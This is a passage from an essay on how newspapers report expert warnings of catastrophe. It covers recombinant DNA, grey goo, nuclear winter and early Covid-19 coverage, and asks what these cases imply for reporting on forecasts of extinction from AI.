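This inference doesn't work. Domestication leads to more deaths only if the warning is right and direct reporting would have led people to prevent some of them. When a warning turns out to be wrong, the disaster doesn't happen, so nobody dies from it however the press reported the warning. Such a case is evidence of how often warnings are right, but not of how much clear reporting would have helped if this one had been.

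It is also hard to work out which warnings were wrong. The biologists of 1974 may have been mistaken about the danger, or their precautions may have prevented an accident. The mouse experiments suggest that they were mostly mistaken. There has been no nuclear war to test whether Sagan was right that smoke would cause a nuclear winter. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that in only four had governments acted against a danger that wasn't real. Most of the alarms concerned things like chemicals and food, so the result can't be applied to forecasts of extinction, but it suggests that people are too quick to call a warning false.

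For human extinction there is a further problem, which is that no historian will ever be able to study a correct forecast of it.

Some warnings of smaller disasters have been right. Covid-19 is a disease, not a technology, but early coverage of it shows how a familiar comparison can mislead. In late January 2020, BuzzFeed News told readers to worry about the flu, not the coronavirus. A few days later, the *Washington Post* ran a headline calling flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". The headline was correct that week, because the United States had fewer than ten confirmed coronavirus cases, while flu was killing thousands of Americans that winter.

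It was a poor guide to the following months because the new disease was spreading exponentially. Imagine that flu kills 100 people a day and a new virus kills one, but that deaths from the virus double every four days. It will overtake flu after

$$4 \times \log_2 100 \approx 27 \text{ days}$$

Readers who took the comparison as advice would have felt safe for most of the time they had left to prepare for Covid-19, which went on to kill more than a million Americans.

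Many articles on AI make the same kind of comparison when they point out that deepfakes and biased software hurt more people today than superintelligence does. That is true, but it would also be true a year before a catastrophe. Reporters had stronger evidence of danger in January 2020, when they could look at hospitals in Wuhan and at case counts that were rising by the day, whereas nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Many of the reporters who compared the virus with flu were also quoting doctors, so this was at least partly a failure of expert advice. Knowing how the pandemic turned out also makes it easy to forget the outbreaks that stayed small, for which a comparison with flu would have been good advice.

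A fairer test, which nobody seems to have run, would start with warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could list every disaster that some minimum number of qualified experts predicted in, say, the 1990s, record how the press reported each prediction, and only then look up what happened.

### How AI differs

The earlier cases are an imperfect guide to AI for other reasons too.

| Warning | Who gave it | What already existed | How people could test it |
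|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists who did the research | The first gene-splicing experiments | By giving the bacteria to mice |
| Grey goo | An engineer, a computer executive and a novelist | Nanoparticles, but no self-copying machines | By asking whether chemistry and physics allow such machines |
| Nuclear winter | Scientists who studied atmospheres | Tens of thousands of warheads | With climate models and data on volcanoes and Martian dust storms |
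| Extinction from AI | Company leaders, their staff and academics | Chatbots and AI agents, but no superintelligence | By testing today's models, which may behave differently from later ones |

Biologists working on recombinant DNA warned about their own technology long before AI developers did, although people often say that AI is unusual in this respect. Berg and his colleagues stopped the experiments they considered most dangerous, even though this held back their own research somewhat, whereas the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement and carried on. Reporters had little reason to suspect the biologists of a sales pitch in 1974, when the industry barely existed. They have much more reason to suspect AI companies of one now, so they are more likely to discount these warnings than those about gene splicing.

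Editors covering AI also have many more familiar harms to choose from, including layoffs, deepfakes, lawsuits over suicides and arguments about electricity bills. In 2003 nanotechnology had hardly any known victims, and a journalist who found grey goo too outlandish had few other dangers to write about. An editor in 2026 could run a story about a familiar AI harm every day without ever covering forecasts of extinction. The pressure towards familiar angles is therefore likely to be stronger for AI than the weak pressure that existed for nanotechnology.

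Newspapers had good reason to change the story when Drexler later played down runaway machines and when Sagan's team lowered its estimates. Some experts have always rejected the extreme forecasts about AI, but the people making them have mostly not withdrawn them, and several repeated them in September 2026. If coverage of extinction fades again while the forecasters' views stay the same, the nanotechnology precedent will not justify it.

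The NIH could make university biologists follow its safety rules by threatening to withdraw their grants, so it mattered less whether the public understood the details. But AI companies pay for their own research. A government that wanted to stop them from building something would have to pass a law, and would probably face heavy lobbying and need voters' support, so it is more important for voters to know what the forecasters said.
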